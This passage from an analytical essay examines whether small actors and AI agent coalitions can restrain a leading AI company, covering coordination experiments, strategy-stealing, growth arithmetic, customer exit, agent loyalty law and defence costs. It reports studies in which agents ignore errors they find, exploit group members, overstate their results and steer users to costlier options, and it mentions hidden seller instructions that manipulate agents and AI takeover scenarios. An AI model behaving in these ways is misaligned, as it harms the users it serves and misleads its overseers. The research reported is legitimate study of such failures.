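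The foragers had advantages that AI users lack. In a band of twenty adults, a man twice as strong as each of the others has less than a tenth of the total strength. Even if the others never cooperated, the contest formula with m = 2 would give him only 17%. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of times as much computing power as the owner of an average phone. The strong man also has to sleep, and Boehm thought hunting weapons had made strength less important, because a weak person with a spear can kill a strong one. Members of a band also see each other every day, so they notice who is boasting and who isn't helping.

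### Whether AI agents act together

The small systems could run the coalition themselves. An AI agent doesn't tire and can contact thousands of others in minutes, which should make organising easier. But the agents would still have to detect a threat, alert one another and act.

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site where only AI agents can post, comment and vote, provides the largest sample of agents left mostly to themselves. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) covers 90,704 of its agents over three weeks. The researchers searched about 60,000 technical discussions for cooperation, defined as at least three agents exchanging at least five comments over half an hour or more. They found 164 cases, of which only eleven (6.7%) reached their threshold for success. On average, the results were clearly worse than those of similar threads with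 a single agent.

The result is weaker than it looks. Yee and Koh point out that groups may have gathered around harder problems. Their scoring also favours code, because a discussion that solved a problem without producing any code could earn at most 0.3 points, and success required 0.5. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites evidence that posting on the site peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that human operators often prompted it. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that people had overwhelmingly driven the viral stories of agents founding religions and declaring hostility to humanity. The site therefore offers little evidence that agents organise themselves, either to write software or to resist anybody, though it does show that putting thousands of agents in contact doesn't make them a coalition.

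Some models fail to help others even when they lose nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested agents that needed information held by other agents. To find out what was going wrong, the researchers had the software send every necessary request automatically, so the agents only had to answer. OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini still completed fewer than 20% of the tasks they could have. This isn't free-riding, because the agents saved nothing by staying silent. So a coalition can't assume its members will share warnings just because they lose nothing by sharing. These are older models, though, and newer ones may behave differently.

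Instructions can change how agents coordinate. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2026) had groups of ten agents guess numbers that should add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all adjusted in the same way, the total swung back and forth past the target. When Riedl gave the agents personalities and asked them to think about what the others might do, they settled into stable, distinct roles, with some guessing high and others low, but overall success rates hardly changed. The smallest model named in the results, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, largely failed to coordinate even with these instructions, which is discouraging for networks of phones because they can only run small models.

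*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on why groups fail to act. In the study, Anthropic's Claude models wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a manager divided the work among eight coders running on the same model.

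With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis patients caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest one when the task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation.

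Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a crowd to leave an emergency to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, so they found fewer dangerous errors. When they found one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The gap fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The link was weaker for the news recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

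Several obvious remedies didn't reliably help, including a group chat, having the agents review each other's work, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. The best results came from naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anybody's work, and having the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. This suggests that a coalition should decide in advance who watches the large actor and who responds, instead of asking everyone to be vigilant.

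The comparison is limited because these agents worked for the same manager and had no opponent, so nobody was trying to bribe or disable the safety lead. In a real coalition, the lead would be the obvious member to bribe. Appointing several leads from different organisations would make that harder, but each might again leave the work to the others.

Agents have occasionally organised a defence without being told to. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues gave six agents email accounts and control of their own computers, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to use or trick them. One researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Later their owner reminded them to check their email and reply to everything, and both posted summaries of their recent activity in a shared channel. Doug noticed that the researcher had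 made the same request to both and warned Mira that it was an attempt to probe their systems. Mira agreed to refuse such requests in future.

This is a small example of what a coalition of AI systems would need to do. One member recognised a pattern, and its warning changed another's behaviour, although the owner had only asked them to deal with their email. But the threat came from a researcher who was asking for a favour and couldn't punish them for refusing. Doug and Mira also ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and had the same owner, so they had no conflicting interests.

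In another test, the agents' closeness was a weakness. A researcher emailed both agents, claiming to be their real owner and warning that an impostor had taken over his account on Discord, the chat service they used. Both correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account. When the person using it replied that he was their creator, they accepted that as proof and congratulated each other on having caught the trick. An impostor who had taken over the account could have given the same answer and deceived both agents.

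## What happens if the leader improves faster than everyone else?

A company can pull ahead of a coalition by growing faster, without fighting or bribing anybody. The smaller actors' obvious response is to copy whatever makes the company grow.

Game theorists use a similar idea to prove that the second player in noughts and crosses can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then follow that strategy as though playing second, since an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

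Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, applied this idea to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagined a world where an AI with goals nobody wants holds 1% of all resources and people hold the other 99%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group could copy the AI's way of gaining influence. Every group should then end up with as much influence as the AI, so people would keep their 99%. This works if, for any strategy the AI could use, a group with similar resources has an equivalent one that gains it "flexible influence", which the group can use later for whatever it decides it wants.

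The condition about size is a problem for small AI systems. In Christiano's example the dangerous actor is small, but here it is larger than anyone trying to copy it. A group with 1% of the resources can search for software flaws much as a large company does, but it can't copy a strategy that begins with building a $10 billion data centre. To copy strategies like that, small actors would have to pool their resources until they matched the leader.

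### When copying fails

Copying an AI's strategy also requires an AI of similar ability that does what its owner wants. Christiano thinks that if developers can't build one, an AI that doesn't do what its owner wants will have a skill nobody else can copy. Small systems are usually weaker than the leader's models, and they may not do what their owners want. For example, a clinic that downloads an open-weight model also gets any hidden faults from its training.

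Another condition is that both sides can make the same threats. An AI that doesn't need food or clean air could threaten a war that would kill everyone, and people couldn't credibly threaten the same in return. Small systems face a similar imbalance, since a large company can threaten a volunteer with a lawsuit that would lose him his house, but he can't threaten the company with anything comparable.

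To keep their share, people must also reinvest as much of their earnings as the most ambitious actor does. Christiano notes that those who care less than average about the long term will have less influence over it. Suppose a company and a household both earn 20% a year on what they own, but the company reinvests all its earnings and the household spends half. After ten years the company has 6.2 times what it started with and the household has 2.6 times. Most people buy a computer to use it, and few would spend the money it saves them on more chips.

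In a reply to a reader, Christiano added that people might hand their resources to an AI that isn't on their side because it seems a good idea at the time. A business does something similar when it buys from the leading provider because the leader's model is the best value. That makes sense for the business, but it also helps pay for the leader's next model.

The reader, Wei Dai, also objected that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI assistant that defers to its user might then repeat the user's mistakes while its rival exploits them. Christiano replied that users could leave the strategy to the assistant, asking it to acquire influence and keep them in control of it. He argued that the assistant would know as much as its rival about which resources were useful. That may work for someone whose assistant is as good as the leader's, but the owners of small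 systems generally don't have one.

### The arithmetic of unequal growth

If the small actors can't copy the leader's growth, they can work out how long they have. Let s be the leader's share of all resources and s₀ its share at the start. If its growth rate exceeds everyone else's by d a year, compounded continuously, then after t years:

s / (1 − s) = s₀ / (1 − s₀) · e^(d·t)

If a leader has 20% of all resources, the ratio of its resources to everyone else's is 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. It holds half of the total when that ratio reaches 1. With a growth advantage of d = 0.5, the ratio takes ln(4) / 0.5, or about 2.8 years, to quadruple. That advantage is large but not absurd. If everyone else's resources doubled every year, the leader's would have to grow 3.3-fold each year.

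| Leader's starting share | Years to reach half if d = 0.25 | If d = 0.5 | If d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 8.4 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

OpenAI had 11% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. To reach half, it would need to keep a growth-rate advantage of 0.5 for more than four years, and advantages often don't last that long. If the leader with 20% kept its advantage for only one year before the others matched its growth rate, its share would rise to 29% and stay there.

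The same reasoning applies to model quality. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, and Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. A follower six months behind is therefore about 7 points behind. If everyone's progress doubled to 28 points a year and the follower stayed six months behind, the gap would be 14 points.

The gap grows more if only the leader speeds up. Suppose the follower starts 7 points behind and continues at 14 points a year, while the leader moves at 28. After a year the gap is 21 points. The follower's model is then as good as the leader's was nine months earlier, compared with six months at the start, but at its own speed the follower would need eighteen months to reach the leader's current level.

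Tom Davidson has argued in work for the research organisation Forethought that one country could outgrow the rest of the world if growth kept accelerating. A follower that stays six months behind produces a constant fraction of the leader's output if growth is steady, but a shrinking fraction if growth accelerates. Suppose the leader's output doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three and so on, and a follower takes the same path six months later. When the leader completes its first doubling, it produces 1.4 times as much as the follower. When it completes its fifth, about eleven months later, it produces nearly nine times as much. No economy could keep doubling faster and faster for long, but a few such doublings might leave other countries unable to resist the leader.

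### Is AI already speeding up the leaders?

The best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studied unpublished data and interviewed about fifteen staff. Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this.

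That estimate is sensitive to the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4 times. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later improvement. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

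Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its researchers found most informative. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can restrain a company whose cooperation it needs.

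Anthropic's own statements have moved in the same direction. In a public report in August, the company said AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, it was less sure and called more than a doubling plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

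On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its new Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold in its safety policy for a doubling of progress due to AI, though it was uncertain. The next day, it announced in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true. Anthropic has motives to impress investors and to reassure regulators, so its statements could err in either direction.

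Doubling overall progress takes a much larger change in how researchers work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Models improve because developers use more training compute and find better methods. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four without compute growing faster, better methods must contribute three units, so researchers must find them three times as fast.

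Finding them takes both labour, L, and computing power for experiments, E. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(L × E), so tripling it with E unchanged takes nine times the labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that AI is now speeding up their work about tenfold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model feel about 12 times as productive as they would without AI. That is close to Cotra's guess, but people often misjudge their own productivity, so the match may be luck.

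Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people. If she is right, open projects can't make up the difference by recruiting volunteers, the resource they can attract most easily.

Several forecasters have brought their dates forward in response. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, infer from METR's figures that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model put the chance of this much acceleration by November below 4%. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several extrapolate the same recent speed-up,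 so their rough agreement adds little confidence.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, shares much of their alarm, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Christiano, speaking for himself, now sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or somebody will overthrow the government. Mother Jones describes such an early date as an outlier even among people who worry about AI taking over.

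Faster research doesn't automatically give a company a larger share of the world's resources. The company still has to sell the better models, buy chips and wait for power stations to be built, or use the models to take resources by force or fraud. The growth advantage in the table could therefore be much smaller than METR's estimate of the research speed-up might suggest.

### Models that stay inside the lab

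Anthropic built the models behind much of this acceleration for its own use and hasn't released them. The Indian Express lists three, using METR's names for them. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

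A model is harder to copy before its release because rivals can't train on its answers, test its weaknesses or find out what has become possible. The usual measurements of capability lag also understate the gap, because they compare open-weight models with the best public ones. If a company uses a new model for three months before releasing it, an open-weight developer that appears to be six months behind is really nine months behind.

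During those months, the company can use the model to build the next one. Anthropic's staff reported about twice the productivity gain from their best internal model as they had reported from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Suppose a rival has as many researchers as the leader, but its AI gives them only half the boost and it has a tenth of the computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the rival would find new methods at about 22% of the leader's rate (√(0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.22). Most of the gap comes from the rival's lack of computing power, which it couldn't fix by getting hold of the leader's model.

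Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details might give others a roadmap to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right about the danger, but if the details would help rivals, they could copy at least part of what makes Anthropic fast, and the company is protecting its lead by withholding the details.

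### What could keep the followers close

AI companies' secrets tend to leak. Researchers change employers, companies publish papers, and customers can train their own models on a released model's answers. Lifland and colleagues expect China will probably be able to steal the training recipe for an AI that can replace human researchers, and maybe its weights. Such a theft would reduce the leader's advantage over another government, but it would help a local clinic only if the thieves gave the resulting model away.

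Copying also spares the follower the failed experiments. If a leader tries a hundred ideas to find one that works, a rival who hears which one worked needs to run only one experiment. As good ideas become harder to find, the leader has to try more of them for each improvement, while the work of copying each improvement may hardly increase. Copying is probably the small actors' best hope of staying close, but it depends on them learning of the leader's discoveries within months.

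The acceleration might also run into limits. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but its researchers changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they learned more. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method that matched a recent human one they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Fable 5 2%, and both overstated their results.

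This is compatible with METR's findings, because Epoch AI tested models working alone, whereas people still direct most of the research at Anthropic. An assistant that writes code and runs experiments can make a researcher much faster without having good ideas of its own. But Epoch AI's result counts against forecasts that AI will soon take over the whole research process, unless the newer internal models are much more inventive.

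In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that AI completes much shorter tasks there than forecasts based on standard tests predicted. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could finish 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. Naam has little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, so the comparison can't settle whether METR is right about Anthropic.

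The leaders could also choose to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown in September, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. If the leaders stopped for six months while everyone else continued, open-weight developers could nearly catch up with the models already on sale. The leaders therefore have a strong reason to insist that their rivals stop too. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's filing as a refusal to slow down alone and a claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would give people more time to make AI safe, but it would also preserve the leaders' advantage.

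## Does the freedom to leave or bargain restrain a dominant provider?

However far ahead an AI company gets, it needs customers' money to pay for its chips. Customers who can leave therefore have some power over it, even if none of them could build a comparable model. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and contrasted it with "voice", which means staying and complaining. Exit works only if it hurts the provider, and one with millions of customers may hardly notice a single customer leaving.

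### Why a large group can mistreat its members

Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) model this worry in *The Delegation Dilemma*. Agents can work alone or join a group run by one of its members, the centre. Each group's m members, including the centre, equally split a fixed cost κ per round. Every member except the centre also loses ℓ per round by giving up control. Hospitals that shared an AI system, for example, would each pay less but couldn't decide alone how it worked.

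Joining saves a member κ − κ/m per round. That makes up for the loss of control if the saving is at least ℓ, so the smallest attractive group has

m ≥ κ / (κ − ℓ)

The centre can exploit a member by taking d from it every round. Nobody can change groups for L rounds, after which an exploited member leaves with probability α. After each round, the game continues with probability δ. When a member leaves, the centre's share of the cost rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1), so the departure costs it κ/(m(m − 1)) per round. In a group of three that is a sixth of the fixed cost, and in a group of 30 it is 1/870. The centre has no reason to exploit anyone as long as

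α · δ^L · κ / (m(m − 1)) ≥ d · (1 − δ^L)

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call such a group accountable. Solving for m gives the size of the largest one, rounded down to a whole number:

m_max = (1 + √(1 + 4C)) / 2, where C = α · κ · δ^L / (d · (1 − δ^L))

They set κ = 1, ℓ = 0.6, d = 0.4, δ = 0.99, L = 5 and α = 1. The smallest attractive group then has three members, since 1/0.4 = 2.5. Since 0.99⁵ is about 0.951, C is about 48.5 and the largest accountable group has seven members. In a group of seven, the centre gains about 1.96 by exploiting one member for five rounds, but loses about 2.26 over the rest of the game by losing that member. In a group of eight, the loss falls to 1.70, so the centre gains more than it loses by exploiting a member. Thirty agents would have to form at least five separate groups for every agent to be in an accountable one.

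The limit changes with the terms of membership:

| Change to the original numbers | Largest accountable group |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Exploitation leads to departure only a quarter of the time | 4 |
| Members can leave after every round | 16 |
| Members can leave only every 20 rounds | 3 |
| The shared cost is half as large again | 9 |

On this view, short contracts help customers a lot, because a provider that mistreats them has less time to profit from it before they can leave.

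When a member leaves one of these groups, everyone who stays shares the missing payment, so the centre bears only a small part of it. A company, however, loses the whole subscription when a customer leaves. Whether it mistreats a customer will therefore depend less on how many others it has than on whether it can gain more by doing so than the subscription is worth. The formula better fits a cooperative, such as hospitals that share a model, or a coalition of small actors against a company. The leaders of such a coalition might themselves end up exploiting its members.

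### Thirty agents and their leaders

To see what AI agents would do, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. In five, all the agents started in one group under a randomly chosen centre, and in the other five they started out independent. Each simulation lasted 20 periods of five rounds. Exploited members always noticed and had to leave at the end of the period, but they could often rejoin later.

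No centre kept control of everybody. In 117 of the 200 periods, at least two groups had between three and seven members, but these groups didn't last. They attracted new members by offering lower costs, sometimes growing to 14, then exploited them and broke up. Exploitation also began in groups within the limit. Luna started exploiting somebody in 21% of its decisions as the centre of a group of three to seven.

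Sharing costs made the agents richer overall, but the centres took 91.9% of the gains when the agents began independent and 104.4% when they began under one centre. A share above 100% means that the other members, as a group, would have been better off alone. So competition between several leaders may prevent a monopoly but still leave little for everyone else.

The researchers also gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the same decisions that Luna had faced. Both models almost always volunteered to lead. In 1,988 matched decisions about exploitation, Sol began exploiting at least one more member in 41.80% of cases and Luna in 31.79%. The researchers had told the agents to maximise their own payoff, so these results are evidence of how the models pursue a selfish goal, not of how selfish they would be when working for a user.

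### Replaceable members and collective exit

The models' written explanations suggest a reason for the difference. In the 440 cases where only Sol chose exploitation, Luna's explanations mostly concerned the higher costs after a member left, while Sol's mostly concerned the chance that others would soon take the member's place. A model's explanation may not give the real cause of its choice, but Sol's reasoning points to a weakness in exit as a restraint. Leaving has less effect if the member is soon replaced, and the formula assumes that this never happens.

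Suppose instead that the centre finds a replacement after one period. It then loses about 0.11 instead of 2.26 when a member of a group of seven leaves, while it still gains 1.96 from exploitation. The centre would remain accountable only in a group of two, which is too small to be worth joining. AI companies are in a similar position while their market grows quickly. Business spending on using AI rose more than fivefold in the year to 2026, so a provider could lose many customers and still end the year with more than it had at the start.

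Members have more power if they leave together. Suppose all 29 ordinary members of a group of 30 would leave for good as soon as the centre exploited any of them. The centre would then have to pay the whole fixed cost instead of a thirtieth of it, and would lose about 92 over the rest of the game. It would gain only 1.96 by exploiting one member or 57 by exploiting all 29, so it would be better off exploiting nobody. With the other numbers unchanged, this threat would keep groups of up to 48 accountable, compared with seven when members leave one at a time. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues mention collective exit as a possible remedy, along with audits, reputation and legal penalties, but they didn't simulate it.

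The threat to leave is harder to believe if leaving means losing a lot. A member who wasn't being exploited would give up savings of 0.37 per round by going to work alone, and would be tempted, as usual, to let others make the sacrifice. If the 29 moved together to a group led by one of them, they would lose almost nothing, but exploitation could soon be as profitable for their new centre as it was for the old one.

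Personal AI agents might organise such a move, just as Duettmann hopes they would organise other coalitions. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents could also make switching easier. Agents could do the tedious work of comparing providers and moving accounts that keeps many people from leaving when they want to.

### Bargaining through unequal agents

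A customer can also get better terms just by threatening to leave. But an agent that bargains for a customer may face a stronger agent working for the other side, and the customer may not realise that they got a worse deal as a result.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 test in which Claude agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each employee told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell and received a $100 budget, and the agents then worked for a week without consulting them. In the market whose deals people carried out, everyone had the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel markets, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead.

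For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial relative to the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices.

The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice that they had done worse. On a fairness scale of 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's deals 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. The participants were friendly colleagues trading for small sums, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its better models are worth paying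 for. Still, the finding counts against exit as a restraint, because someone who doesn't notice a loss has no reason to leave. In the model above, exit can't restrain a centre of any group if α is zero.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had older models negotiate over cars, electronics and houses. Compared with negotiations between two copies of the strong model DeepSeek-R1, buyers with a weaker model paid 1 to 2% more and sellers with a weaker model received 7 to 14% less. Zhu and colleagues worry about shoppers whose phones run small models while merchants use large ones in the cloud. Some shoppers might accept paying 2% more for privacy and independence, but they would be less willing to accept an agent that ignored their budget, as the smallest model in the main test did in about 12% of cases.

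Newer models show a similar weakness. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, in which the buyer knew more than the seller about likely demand. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that would lose money for one side in 19.2% of cases. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest never did. This is fairly easy to fix, because an ordinary program that could run on any laptop can calculate the profit and block a bad contract.

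But capability didn't determine who got the better deal. When the strongest models from different companies negotiated, Alibaba's Qwen kept only 27% of the gains as a seller, compared with 48% for Google's Gemini. The patience in the agents' instructions mattered much more, explaining 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced in how the two sides divided the gains. A party that can wait doesn't have to accept a poor offer, and a user can tell a small model to be patient as easily as a large one.

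An agent also has to recognise when it is in a strong position. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied the time pressure on each side and the quality of its alternatives if talks failed. The models largely ignored both, and conceded more from a strong position than from a weak one. If current models still do this, a customer who could easily switch providers might get no better terms than one who couldn't.

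### Whose side the agent is on

A personal agent can also work against its user, with or without instructions from a seller. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the emails and profiles of 32 invented people and asked the models to recommend flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes. The requests and options were the same for each person, but eight models consistently recommended more expensive options to richer people.

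Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, averaging $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. A gap isn't always against the user's interests, since a rich traveller who says only "I have a meeting in Chicago" may welcome a better seat. But some models also showed a gap when the user had asked for the cheapest option. Larger models served users' interests no better than smaller ones. Hiding people's financial details almost eliminated the gap for flights, but hiding only their employment details raised GPT-5.5's gap for insurance from $122 to $171 a month. Users can protect themselves by keeping their finances private, but they would then get less help with a budget or a debt.

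These models favoured expensive sellers without being told to, so running an agent at home wouldn't necessarily prevent such behaviour. It would prevent a provider from adding secret instructions later. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a platform's shopping assistant with hidden orders to favour certain sellers even when others are cheaper. Such orders would break the duty of loyalty in the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that this duty requires a human agent to act for the client's benefit in everything connected with the job.

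Several writers want AI agents to meet the same standard. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) suggests placing the duty on the companies that design and deploy the agents, which avoids treating software as a legal person. It also discusses a user who asks which vape is best. Refusing to answer would protect the user's health but override their choice, and the paper proposes that the agent give advice without acting as a moral authority.

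*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) calls for agents that are independent of the large platforms. It concedes that ensuring an agent's loyalty is "far from solved", and that a company that starts out serving users may later find it more profitable to serve itself. Even loyal agents can leave all their users worse off when many of them compete for the same thing.

### Which remedies are law

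Even a loyal agent needs access to the services its user wants to compare or leave. American law currently favours the platforms. Pattison and colleagues explain that companies can ban agents in their terms of service, block them technically and sue those who get round the block. Amazon won a preliminary injunction against the AI company Perplexity, and the standard emerging from that case would require an agent to have permission from the platform as well as the user. Platforms have a lot of money at stake. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that AI shopping assistants could account for up to $385 billion of American online sales by 2030.

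US Senator Mark Warner's discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would reverse the rule by giving users a right to appoint an agent on any platform with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. AI services count as platforms, so a large chatbot would have to admit other companies' agents too. The agents would have to follow the user's directions, keep records and avoid benefiting themselves at the user's expense, and no contract could waive these duties. Agent providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The draft counts a person who runs an agent only for themselves as a provider, so someone running an agent on their own laptop would also have to register.

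Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and it was before a Senate committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it that month. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. The bill doesn't settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. For instance, an agent asked to "book a good hotel in New York" might choose one that costs far more than the user expected. Sellers could also hide instructions in their web pages to manipulate agents. Goodman (2026) points out in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that loyalty would be hard to verify anyway, because even a well-meaning provider may not fully control what its agents do.

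The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to support interoperability, which lets competing services work together, but Goodman reports that enforcement against Meta and Apple has proved difficult. Since 2018, EU law has also included a right to data portability, which lets people take data they have provided to one company to another, but not what the company has inferred about them. Warner first proposed portability and interoperability rules for American social networks in 2019, but Congress hasn't passed them.

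The best evidence that portability works comes from telephones. A 1996 American law required landline companies to let customers keep their numbers when they switched, and regulators later extended this to mobile phones. Goodman credits the change with spurring competition among mobile carriers. But instructions that a business has refined for one AI model may work badly with another, while a phone number works the same on any network. Customers who move their chat history to a new provider may still have to spend weeks adjusting their work to its model.

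*Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step* (Raffel, 2025) proposes avoiding this dependence by using local open-weight models that learn their owner's tastes and writing style. Companies often retire models their customers rely on, but no provider could retire a local one. Raffel admits that choosing and setting up a local model is still too complicated for most people. Raffel also wants governments to pay for public models, in case companies stop giving theirs away. Switzerland has begun to do this with Apertus, an open model that two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025.

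A public model can help even people who never use it, because it limits how badly other providers can treat them before they leave. In the game designed by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, working alone costs 1 per round. A member of a group of 30 does better on average than it would alone unless the centre exploits it in more than 92% of rounds. If a public service reduced the cost of working alone to 0.8, the member would be better off leaving once the centre exploited it in more than 42% of rounds.

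## Can locally run defences withstand a stronger attacker?

A cheap alternative helps customers who want to leave a provider, but it doesn't protect them from a company, government or AI system that breaks into their machines, deceives them or makes them ill. How well small actors survive such attacks depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack with those needed to defend.

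### Making defence cheaper than attack

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, wants to shift that balance through d/acc, or "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Tang counts on this programme to keep her kami alive among unbounded systems. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin argues for speeding up technologies that are more useful for protection than for harm, and for choosing versions that don't give more power to a central authority. He thinks these aims belong together because small communities can stay independent when defence is easy, as the Swiss have. If defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest.

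In the earlier example, one actor has 40% of all resources and sixty others have 1% each. The large actor can attack the others one at a time, so each small actor is safe only if every dollar it spends on defence forces the attacker to spend more than forty. If all sixty run the same software, the attacker may need to find only one flaw to break into all of them.

Encryption far exceeds that ratio. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker might have to try, but adds almost nothing to the owner's work. A phone can encrypt a message with a 128-bit key in an instant. An attacker trying a trillion trillion keys a second would need about 11 million years to try them all. In practice, attackers instead look for a mistake in the software or steal the key from the phone.

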